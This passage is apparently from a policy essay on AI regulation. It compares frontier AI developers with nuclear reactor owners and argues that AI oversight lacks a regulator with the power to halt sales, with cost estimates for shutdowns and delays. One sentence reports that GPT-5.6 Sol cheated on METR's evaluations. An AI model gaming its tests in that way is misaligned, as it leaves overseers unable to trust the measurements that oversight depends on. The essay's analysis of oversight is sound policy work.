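Making quality visible was also not enough. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, but biologists still rushed because journals and universities rewarded them for being first. Nursing homes had public ratings too, but measurement improved behaviour only in the nuclear case, where the regulator could shut down a plant over bad results. A shutdown also costs the owner money after a near miss, long before any disaster that would exceed its liability. Price regulation had weakened that penalty by letting utilities recover their costs.

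Electricity is also a market without much of a race. A reactor that closes for a month of repairs reopens to sell the same product at roughly the same price, and no rival has taken its place, so the owner loses only a month's income by being cautious. In protein science, by contrast, a team that takes an extra month may lose most of the credit for years of work.

### Frontier AI under the same conditions

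Frontier developers bear about as much of the cost of failure as reactor owners do. They lose business when a product breaks down but would pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe.

An AI model is much harder to inspect than a nuclear reactor. Everyone can agree that a reactor has shut down unexpectedly, but an AI model can cheat on the tests meant to measure it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's. America's nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would be the nearest equivalent, but they would work at a company's invitation and could not order the company to stop.

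That power to stop is the main thing missing in AI. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but this does not clearly cover a test inside an American laboratory. The US government delayed the release of GPT-5.6 by asking, but a company might refuse such a request. California's maximum fine for breaking a published safety framework is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

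A regulator with the power to halt sales would give AI developers more financial reason to be careful, though the effect would perhaps be smaller than in nuclear power. If Anthropic had to stop selling for 30 days after a serious incident, it would lose about $5.5 billion. Rough estimates put the cost of a month's delay at $0.7 billion to $2.8 billion, so an extra month of testing would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of such a shutdown by 13 to 50 percentage points. A reactor's owner can often justify maintenance that cuts the chance of a shutdown by much less, because repairs don't let a competitor get ahead. To have a similar effect in AI, the shutdown would have to be considerably longer, or the rule would have to make every developer wait the same month.
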